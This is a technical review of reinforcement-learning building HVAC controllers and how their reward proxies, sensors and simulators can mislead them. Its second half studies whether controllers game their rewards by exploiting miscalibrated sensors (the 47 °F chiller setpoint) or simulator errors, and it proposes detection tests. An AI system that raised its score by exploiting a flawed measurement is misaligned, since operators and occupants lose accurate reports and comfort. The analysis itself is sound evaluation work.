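Guo and colleagues gave their controller only four choices during the day. It could open the outdoor-air damper to 20% or 100% and set the chilled water to 6.7 or 10 °C. On mild days it opened the damper fully and used the warmer water, which takes less energy to produce. The room stayed near its setpoint.

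On a hot day, the controller also started with the warmer water, but by around noon the warmer water couldn't keep the room cool even with the damper at its minimum. The controller should have switched to colder water but didn't, and a separate safety rule made the switch after an hour.

The reward already penalised the warm room so heavily that a perfect optimiser would have chosen the colder water, so the reward didn't cause this problem. Guo and colleagues suggest that the training data included too little hot weather, that the simulator rarely produced the conditions in which the supply air misses its setpoint, or that training hadn't found the best policy. Training had been unstable even with four actions.

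They therefore changed the learning algorithm. The original controller was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of every action on a fixed list and picks the best. Adding more fan speeds, damper positions and water temperatures lengthened the list to 48 combinations. In simulation, they compared this larger DQN with DDPG, which can choose any value within a range. The DQN sometimes let the room reach about 25 °C and used 74% more energy than DDPG, partly because it often kept the water at 5 °C when warmer water would have been enough.

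The simulation also included moisture, so Guo and colleagues added a penalty for relative humidity above 60%. In the simulated August, humidity exceeded that limit 17.4% of the time with DQN and 6.5% with DDPG. Both controllers had the penalty, so the difference shows that DDPG learned better. Measuring how much the penalty helped would require training the same algorithm without it.

### What a temperature reading leaves out

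A cooling coil dries the air when water vapour condenses on its cold surface, and less vapour condenses if the water in the coil is warmer. A controller rewarded only for temperature and energy will therefore favour warmer water as long as the water can still cool the room, even if the air becomes muggy. The Berkeley controller could observe humidity during the experiment, but its reward did not penalise high humidity.

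The added penalty was also fairly mild. If humidity enters the formula as a fraction, a room at 70% humidity incurs a penalty of 0.8, about the same as the penalty for being a third of a degree outside the temperature band. Guo and colleagues tried weights between 2 and 10 and found little difference in control, so choosing the weight was not difficult in this building.

The reward in the Berkeley experiment did not include air quality, but air quality still improved on mild days. The team released carbon dioxide into the room to imitate six people breathing, and its concentration was lower under the learned controller because cooling with outdoor air took the least energy. On a hot day, bringing in outdoor air increases energy use, so the same reward favours closing the damper as far as possible. A fixed minimum opening of 20% then has to protect the occupants' air supply.

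A carbon dioxide term gives the controller a reason to ventilate in any weather. In *Deploying deep reinforcement learning for low-level HVAC control in multi-zone buildings*, Savino, Razzano and colleagues (2025) simulated four classrooms and a corridor in Turin and penalized the square of any concentration above 1,000 parts per million (ppm). Under Guideline 36, winter levels occasionally passed 1,600 ppm early in the day because ventilation started late. One of the two learned controllers had far fewer high readings, although the typical level was slightly lower under Guideline 36. Both learned controllers also used about 14 to 17% less energy than Guideline 36, so ventilating well didn't prevent savings in this simulation.

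The reward used one carbon dioxide value for the whole building. If that value is a simple average, a crowded classroom at 1,600 ppm and four other zones at 600 ppm give 800 ppm, which incurs no penalty. For the same reason, Guideline 36 could appear to perform better or worse than it actually does.

Differences between rooms raise a similar problem for temperature. Savino and colleagues added up how far each zone was above its band and squared the total, so five rooms that are each 1 °C too warm incur the same penalty of 25 as one room that is 5 °C too warm. If they had squared each room's violation before adding, the penalty would have been 5 for the five rooms and 25 for the single room. Their version counts every room, unlike a single sensor in a corridor, but it gives the controller no extra incentive to help the person in the worst room.

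Draughts are harder to include because few buildings measure air speed where people sit. For the lightly dressed person in the 22 °C room, raising the air speed from 0.1 to 0.3 metres per second increases PPD from 17% to about 42%, even though the thermometer reading stays the same. PMV is also calculated for the body as a whole, so it may not reflect discomfort from cold air that blows only on someone's neck or ankles.

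An energy term in the reward may reduce draughts by accident. The learned controllers in Turin ran the fans for longer at lower speeds, because fan power rises roughly with the cube of speed. But where cooling with cold outdoor air uses little energy, the same term could favour blowing more of it into the room. As with carbon dioxide at Berkeley, occupants would benefit only when the lowest-energy way to run the equipment also happened to suit them.

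### When the schedule says everyone has left

The ETH Zurich reward counted temperature only from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m., Monday to Saturday. The office had an occupancy detector, but Silvestri and colleagues used fixed hours because several people with different habits shared the room. Past records showed that people were mostly there from 8:30 a.m. to 9 p.m. The schedule therefore included an extra hour and a half for early arrivals but no time after 9 p.m. for anyone who stayed late.

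The reward gives the controller an incentive to stop cooling before the scheduled end at 9 p.m. The ceiling takes time to cool the room, so opening the valve at 8:45 p.m. incurs an energy penalty immediately, while some of the benefit comes after 9 p.m., when it earns no reward. Since the office was warmest late in the working day, anyone who stayed until 10 p.m. could have spent the last hour in a room above its temperature band, and the score would not have changed.

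The reported violations wouldn't include that hour either, because Silvestri and colleagues used the same schedule to evaluate the controller. When researchers test a controller with the measure they trained it on, the results leave out anything the measure omits, so the controller can appear to improve comfort while making unmeasured conditions that matter to occupants worse.

Some rewards still penalise poor conditions outside scheduled hours. The Pittsburgh reward kept a penalty for low temperatures, and the Turin reward dropped its temperature terms at the end of the day but still penalised high carbon dioxide. Neither would fully protect someone working late, but both limit how far conditions can deteriorate.

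### The case for simple measures

A defender of simple proxies could reply that anyone can check whether a room stayed within a temperature band. An owner can compare the log with a second thermometer in the room, whereas checking a PPD figure requires knowing what the occupants were wearing. A richer comfort term also needs more sensors and weights, each of which can be wrong.

The trials support much of this. In the survey data, air temperature alone predicted how warm or cold people felt better than PMV did. In Indiana, temperature records showed that much of the learned controller's saving came from keeping the house colder. The safety rule at Berkeley could correct the learned controller because the rule relied on a plain temperature reading. The low use of the app in Pittsburgh shows that a controller can't count on occupants to supply a better measure.

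Checking a proxy only confirms that the controller met its written target. To find out whether the target was right, researchers have to measure something that isn't in the reward. Guo and colleagues did this with carbon dioxide, and could have found that saving energy made the air worse instead of better. The same approach would work for comfort without complicating the reward. In the ETH Zurich office, asking each worker twice a day how they felt would have produced about 80 answers per person over the seven weeks. Those answers could have shown whether workers were comfortable at 24 °C, a temperature within the office's allowed band.

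## Whether controllers exploit faulty sensors and faulty models

A comfort term or constraint can fail even when its designers chose the right quantity, because the sensor that measures it may be wrong. The model used to train the controller can also be wrong. Most of these faults just make control worse. A fault is more serious if it raises the controller's reward, because training then pushes the controller to exploit it. The controller can do this without any intent to deceive.

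### A 47 °F setpoint under a 45 °F limit

The chiller plants in the DeepMind trials measured the chilled water's temperature in two places. A master sensor in the shared supply pipe showed whether the plant was keeping to its 45 °F ceiling, and each chiller used a sensor at its own outlet to reach its setpoint. Luo and colleagues describe periods when a chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the master sensor. At a setpoint of 45 °F, the chiller's own sensor read 45 and the master sensor read 43. Warmer water takes less energy to produce, so the learned controller chose a setpoint of 47 °F, which brought the master reading up to 45.

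Luo and colleagues list this among the improvements that the controller discovered. They are right if the master sensor was accurate, because a 45 °F setpoint would have overcooled the water by two degrees, and the controller removed that waste without being given any information about the miscalibration. But if the chiller's sensor was accurate, the water was two degrees over the limit while the master sensor showed that the plant was complying.

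| Accurate sensor | True water temperature at a 45 °F setpoint | True water temperature at a 47 °F setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Master sensor | 43 °F | 45 °F |
| Chiller's own sensor | 45 °F | 47 °F |
| Neither, each wrong by 1 °F | 44 °F | 46 °F |

The controller would behave identically in all three cases. It had a constraint on the master reading and a reward for saving energy, so even a perfect optimiser would have chosen 47 °F, whichever sensor was wrong. Any breach of the true limit would therefore be a specification error, because the written constraint applied to a sensor reading rather than to the actual water temperature the managers cared about.

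Some evidence favours the harmless explanation. When only one chiller runs, all the water in the shared pipe comes from its outlet, so the two sensors should nearly agree. Luo and colleagues plotted the two readings and found that they had drifted apart. In one plot, the gap changed suddenly when someone recalibrated the chiller sensors, which suggests those sensors were at fault. Luo and colleagues don't say whether this fault led to the 47 °F setpoint. The number of disagreeing sensors would also help locate a fault. If all of a plant's chiller sensors read 2 °F higher than the master sensor, one faulty master sensor is a likelier cause than several identical faults.

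Recalibrating a sensor can also cause problems. Once the chiller's sensor reads correctly, a 47 °F setpoint produces 47 °F water, but the controller's networks could have kept predicting 45 °F at that setpoint for some time after the repair. Although the team retrained the networks daily, each day added only about 300 examples to a training set that grew by roughly 10,000 a month.

A stuck sensor would be more dangerous than one with a constant error. Luo and colleagues found stuck sensors in the plant's data, as well as sudden jumps, physically impossible values and sensors whose units didn't match the written constraints. Suppose the master sensor had stuck at 44 °F. All ten networks trained on its readings would predict about 44 °F whatever the setpoint, so the safety margin based on differences between their predictions would almost disappear. The controller could then choose the warmest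 setpoint in its range, 52 °F, without predicting a violation. Automatic checks caught many data faults during the trials, but the team found others only by watching the controller closely or after the plant had returned to its old rules.

### Two thermometers in the Indiana house

Two sensors in the Indiana house also disagreed, but there the disagreement put the learned controller at a disadvantage. Mulayim and colleagues had the controller use the return-air sensor instead of the thermostat's because the former had finer resolution and measured air from the whole house.

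Each hour, the controller planned the heat pump's power use and the temperature it would produce. It couldn't command the power directly, so it sent the planned temperature to the thermostat as a setpoint, rounded to the nearest half degree. The thermostat often stopped the heating before the duct was as warm as planned, because its own sensor already showed the setpoint temperature.

Suppose the plan calls for 7.5 kWh of heat in an hour, and the thermostat stops the heating when only half of that has been delivered. In the controller's initial model, the house stores 4.8 kWh per degree, so the missing 3.75 kWh would leave the air about 0.8 °C cooler than planned. The nightly update compared planned temperatures with measured ones, but its model had no term for heating that stops early. The update could account for the missing heat only by changing the model of the house, for example by increasing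 the estimated heat loss through the walls.

The model did change in that direction. Its estimate of the house's resistance to heat loss fell from 1.07 to about 0.9 °C per kilowatt, further from the MPC model's 2.04. Its estimate of the heat capacity rose, which would also account for missing warmth, but that may have been a real correction, since it moved the estimate closer to the MPC model's value.

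The mismatch might also help explain why the model came to treat sunshine as a source of cooling. If the sun warmed the area around the thermostat, the heating would stop early in sunny hours and the duct would be cooler than planned. The update would then associate sunshine with missing heat. Mulayim and colleagues suggest that the implausible parameters came from the mismatch between planned and actual heating and from the lack of deliberate variation in the controller's actions. They didn't test the thermostat explanation.

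None of this was exploitation, because the reward's penalty for a cold house was much larger than the energy saving from stopping early. But the design left room for exploitation, because the nightly update calculated the reward from the controller's planned temperatures and power use instead of measurements. If the model overestimated how well the house held its heat, a plan that left people cold could still have earned a high predicted reward.

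Mulayim and colleagues could have removed the mismatch between the controller and the thermostat by using the thermostat's own sensor. They accepted the mismatch because that sensor would have given the controller coarser data to learn from. They suggest that later controllers could include the thermostat's behaviour in the model.

### Commands that never arrived

A log can also record control actions that were never carried out. Suppose the house is at 18 °C and the controller sends a setpoint of 20 °C, but the connection fails and the thermostat stays at 18 °C. The log then shows an hour of heating that had no effect. A controller trained on this log underestimates the heat pump's output and may plan too much heating the next day.

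Mulayim and colleagues recommend a read-back check. After sending a command, the software reads the current setpoint from the thermostat and, if it doesn't match the command, leaves that hour out of the training data. This catches lost commands but not heating that stops early, because in those hours the thermostat did receive the setpoint. Comparing the planned power with the heat pump's measured power could catch both, and the house already had a meter for this.

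Lost commands also affected the house with underfloor heating where Manjavacas and colleagues tested their controller. The controller operated the valves through Wi-Fi relays, and the metal enclosures that usually hold such equipment can block much of the signal. The controller acted every half hour, so a disconnected relay could leave a valve in the wrong position until the next decision. The policy didn't learn during the trial, so false records of valve positions couldn't damage it. But Manjavacas and colleagues propose retraining such policies on data from real operation, which would make accurate records much more important.

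Safety overrides also make equipment depart from the controller's commands. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Space Heating* (2018) reports a simulation in which a backup controller switched the heat pump on or off whenever the indoor temperature left the comfort range. A model-based learning controller never learned to predict the temperature near those limits. It kept issuing bad commands, so the backup controller regulated the temperature instead, and comfort violations continued. A model-free controller that learned the value of actions coped well. A safety rule can therefore make the data a controller learns from misleading unless the log records the override.

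The hotel system described by Ali and colleagues avoids this by recording the valve command that was executed, whichever controller issued it. At one stage of development, however, its status labels wrongly showed 78 of 104 units as under active control while its software was sending them no commands. Automated tests caught the error.

### A hotel model that copied correlations

Ali and colleagues had no physics simulator for their first hotel and no permission to experiment with its cooling, so they built a surrogate model from the building's logs. The model predicted what a unit would do next by finding the seven most similar moments in that unit's records and using the changes that followed them.

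The hotel's existing controller opened a chilled-water valve when a room was hot, so open valves and hot rooms appeared together in the logs. A search for moments with an open valve therefore found mostly hot rooms, and for some units the surrogate wrongly predicted that opening the valve would make the room hot. For most units, moving the valve did not change the predicted temperature.

The energy predictions were also unreliable. On 26 of 45 units, the surrogate's energy use was negatively correlated with valve opening (−0.19), whereas the correlation in the original data was between 0.65 and 0.97. A controller trained on such a unit could open the valve fully and receive a smaller energy penalty, but the same policy would use more energy in the hotel. The team could fix the reward that favoured a closed valve by removing a wrong term, but here the controller would learn the wrong behaviour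 even if the reward were entirely correct.

Most of the failures Ali and colleagues report are failures to learn. In one training run for the second hotel, the reward stayed flat for 600,000 steps because the surrogate didn't respond to the controller's actions. In another, the network that estimates future reward produced a value of −34,000. With the discount factor of 0.98, a unit would need a reward of −680 at every step to reach that value, but the comfort term can subtract at most 0.4.

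Ali and colleagues first repaired the surrogate by forcing predicted energy use to rise when a valve opened. This cut the error in six-hour energy predictions to about a sixth of its previous value. A controller trained for one unit also reduced comfort violations from 57.4% to 42.3% and used about 10% less energy than the simulated historical control. Both results came from the surrogate, and they don't present them as evidence about the hotel.

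They eventually stopped using the surrogate for training. Its errors differed from unit to unit, and controllers trained in it tended to drift into conditions that the records didn't cover. Every fix that worked pulled the controller back towards the recorded data, where a simulator was unnecessary. The second version of the controller learns each night directly from the records.

Ali and colleagues call these records "the one teacher always correct about causality". The records correctly show what happened after each action, but they can't show what would have happened at valve positions the existing controller never tried in those conditions. When the team replayed the records to an early form of the second version, its choices drifted 49 to 90 percentage points away from the existing controller's.

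To prevent this, the current version includes a penalty for moving away from an earlier policy's choice:

$$\beta\left(\frac{a-a_0}{10}\right)^2$$

Here a is the new valve position and a₀ is the earlier policy's choice, both in percent. A 30-point difference incurs nine times the penalty of a 10-point difference. But the earlier policy was trained in the surrogate, so some of the surrogate's errors could carry over to the new controller. The team partly checks for this by measuring how often large departures from the existing controller go in the physically correct direction.

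### Fixed limits, a separate baseline and the shadow trial

Training can't change the hotel system's safety limits. A valve can move at most 10 percentage points from its last executed position in each five-minute step. Another rule makes the valve hold its position for three steps and ignores very small changes. A unit loses active control if its measured violation rate reaches 60%, and the software can't send commands to equipment that operators haven't registered as live.

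These limits slow down a bad decision but don't prevent it. A valve that is 60% open can still close completely, though this takes at least half an hour. A room could also be outside its limits more than half the time without triggering the 60% threshold. If a room's sensor reads too low, both the reward and the violation check can miss overheating.

The savings estimate is better protected. A separate regression model predicts from the weather how much energy the hotel would have used under its old controls, and the saving is that prediction minus the metered energy. Ali and colleagues fit the model only to days when the old controls were running, and it uses nothing from the learned controller, so the controller can't improve its reported saving by distorting its own estimate of energy use.

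At the second hotel, this baseline matched total energy use over a 46-day test period to within 0.07%. Over a different 43-day period, after the hotel had begun using more energy for the same weather, its average error was 7.85%, above the team's limit of 5%. An error that large could hide a saving like the 9% at one of the chiller plants, or make one appear where there was none. The baseline also doesn't measure comfort, so energy saved by leaving guests too hot would still count as a saving.

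The learned controller has run in shadow mode on 104 units at the first hotel since 19 September 2026. In the first observations, it generally responded in the right direction, recommending wider valve openings when rooms were warmer (correlation 0.55). On the fan-coil units, it tended to switch between extremes. Their fans were off 23% of the time, but the training data had shown them as always on.

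The trial doesn't show how the learned controller affects comfort or energy use. The energy meter needs repair, so there are no energy readings to compare with the baseline. Even a working meter would measure only energy use under the old controller, which still moves the valves while the learned controller runs in shadow mode. The trial also can't show whether the learned controller would exploit a sensor, because its recommendations never affect the readings.

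Ali and colleagues plan an active trial that alternates the two controllers day by day. They estimate that measuring a 10% saving to within half its value at 68% confidence would take about four weeks, and that a 5% saving would take about four months.

### Sensor faults that look like savings

In *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (2021), Xu, Fu and colleagues simulated faulty thermometers in a four-zone building in California in August. The controller was a deep Q-network meant to keep each zone between 19 and 24 °C. In each simulated minute, each sensor's reading had a fixed chance of being replaced by a random value between 10 and 40 °C. The researchers compared the standard controller with a fault-tolerant version, which estimated the temperature from earlier readings and chose between that estimate and the sensor's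 reading.

These are the results for one zone, with the energy cost of the whole building:

| Chance of a false reading | Standard: time outside band | Standard: energy cost | Fault-tolerant: time outside band | Fault-tolerant: energy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% | 258 | 0.3% | 259 |
| 20% | 16.3% | 235 | 0.4% | 266 |
| 40% | 30.6% | 221 | 0.1% | 302 |
| 80% | 59.6% | 188 | 0.1% | 321 |

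The standard controller used less energy as the sensors failed more often. This is probably because, in hot weather, a falsely low reading stops cooling that a zone needs, while a falsely high one often changes nothing because the cooling is already running. At the highest fault rate, energy cost fell by 27%, which would look like better control to an owner who saw only the bill, but the zone was outside its temperature band most of the time.

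This still isn't exploitation, because the controller didn't learn to seek out false readings, but it shows how exploitation could go unnoticed. Xu and colleagues could measure the violations correctly because the simulator kept the true temperatures, whereas a real building's log would contain only the sensor readings.

Random jumps are also fairly easy to detect. Xu and colleagues didn't test a small constant error like the one at the chiller plant, which would probably be harder to catch because an estimate based on past readings would contain the same error. When each fault lasted five minutes, the fault-tolerant controller left its worst zone outside the band 18% of the time, even though faults began in only a tenth of the steps.

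In field data from the hotel, a network that forecasts temperatures encountered three sudden spikes of 3 to 5 °C, and its predictions settled within nine readings each time. Its filters reject impossible temperatures and limit how much one reading can change the network, but readings from a sensor that drifts by a tenth of a degree a month would pass through all of them.

### Controllers that rely on a simulator's errors

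The clearest sign that a controller has exploited its simulator is that it performs well there and much worse elsewhere. *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control* (2023) trained controllers in a simplified version of EnergyPlus, then tested them in a more detailed version, where all the learned controllers performed significantly worse. The paper suggests that the simplified version may have contained an attractive solution that didn't exist in the detailed one. Relying on that solution would be exploitation, but the paper offers this only as a possible explanation.

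Boitel and Zhang compared a controller trained on one simulated zone with another trained on many varied zones. The general controller cost 8.7% more than the specialised one on the specialised controller's training zone, but 51.4% less on a zone with different thermal behaviour. The specialised controller was clearly fitted to one simulator, though the comparison used only one unfamiliar zone.

Simulators trained on a building's own records can make more basic errors. *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (2022) found that ordinary neural networks could predict room temperatures well from outside conditions while ignoring the heating and cooling. They sometimes predicted a lower temperature with the heating on. The hotel surrogate and the early networks at the chiller plants had the same defect.

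A network can predict past data accurately and still have this problem, so Luo and colleagues relied mainly on their tests against known engineering relationships when deciding whether to deploy one. They accepted somewhat larger prediction errors to get more realistic responses. Another remedy is to build physical laws into the model, which Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues consider especially useful when a model has to predict conditions that weren't in its training data.

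Some simulator errors do little harm. In *How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?* (2025), Columbia University's Building Energy Research Laboratory reports that controllers trained with deliberately wrong thermal properties still controlled temperature effectively. A simulator that gets a wall's insulation wrong still predicts that heating warms the room, so a controller can learn roughly the right response, which it can't do if the simulator gets the direction of the effect wrong. However, Boitel and Zhang's results suggest that even errors in thermal properties can be expensive, so good temperature control doesn't guarantee low cost.

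A simulator can also leave out something that matters. *A Lightweight Calibrated Simulation Enabling Efficient Offline Learning for Optimal Control* (2023) warns that RL controllers are prone to learning false patterns, and its own simulator didn't yet include heat from the sun. In the underfloor-heating project, humidity was one of the strongest influences on the controller's decisions in simulation, but the simulator didn't include the steam that spread from showers through open bathroom doors in the real house. The controller still behaved sensibly, though Manjavacas and colleagues added the steam to the simulator.

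### How to detect a fooled sensor

There appears to be no documented field case of a building controller gaining reward through a misleading sensor reading. The 47 °F setpoint comes closest, and it may have been a correct adjustment. The absence of a clear case is only weak evidence that the problem is rare, because there have been few field trials. Many of them also measure comfort with the same sensor that the reward uses, so a successful exploit would look like good control.

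An independent thermometer where people sit could reveal one. Let R be the reading used in the reward and T the reading from the independent thermometer. Researchers could compare the average gap between them under the learned and old controllers:

$$\text{shift}=\overline{(R-T)}_{\text{learned}}-\overline{(R-T)}_{\text{old}}$$

Suppose the reward uses a temperature sensor near a warm-air vent. Under the old controller, the sensor reads 21 °C when the desks are at 20.5 °C. The learned controller uses short bursts of hot air to keep the sensor at 21 °C while the desks fall to 19 °C. The gap between the sensor and the desks grows from 0.5 to 2 °C. Alternating the controllers by day, as in the chiller trials, would make the weather an unlikely explanation for the larger gap.

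This test wouldn't catch a sensor with a constant error, because the gap would be the same under both controllers. The researchers would also need to compare the independent reading with the actual limit. At the chiller plants, a calibrated thermometer in the shared pipe could have shown whether the water was 45 or 47 °F.

The plant's heat balance is another check. Engineers calculate cooling in tons by multiplying the water flow in gallons per minute by its temperature rise in °F, then dividing by 24. At 2,400 gallons per minute, a true rise of 10 °F means 1,000 tons of cooling. If the supply sensor reads 2 °F too low, the measured rise is 12 °F and the calculated cooling is 1,200 tons. The heat released by the cooling towers should roughly equal the cooling load plus the electricity used by the chillers, so a 20% error could be noticeable if the other sensors were accurate.

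To test whether a learned controller exploited its simulator, researchers would run it and the old controller in both the simulator and the building, then calculate how much worse each scored in the building. An inaccurate simulator that hadn't been exploited should produce similar drops for both, so a much larger drop for the learned controller would suggest that its advantage depended on the simulator's errors. The test would need independent sensors too, because a faulty sensor in the building could hide the drop.
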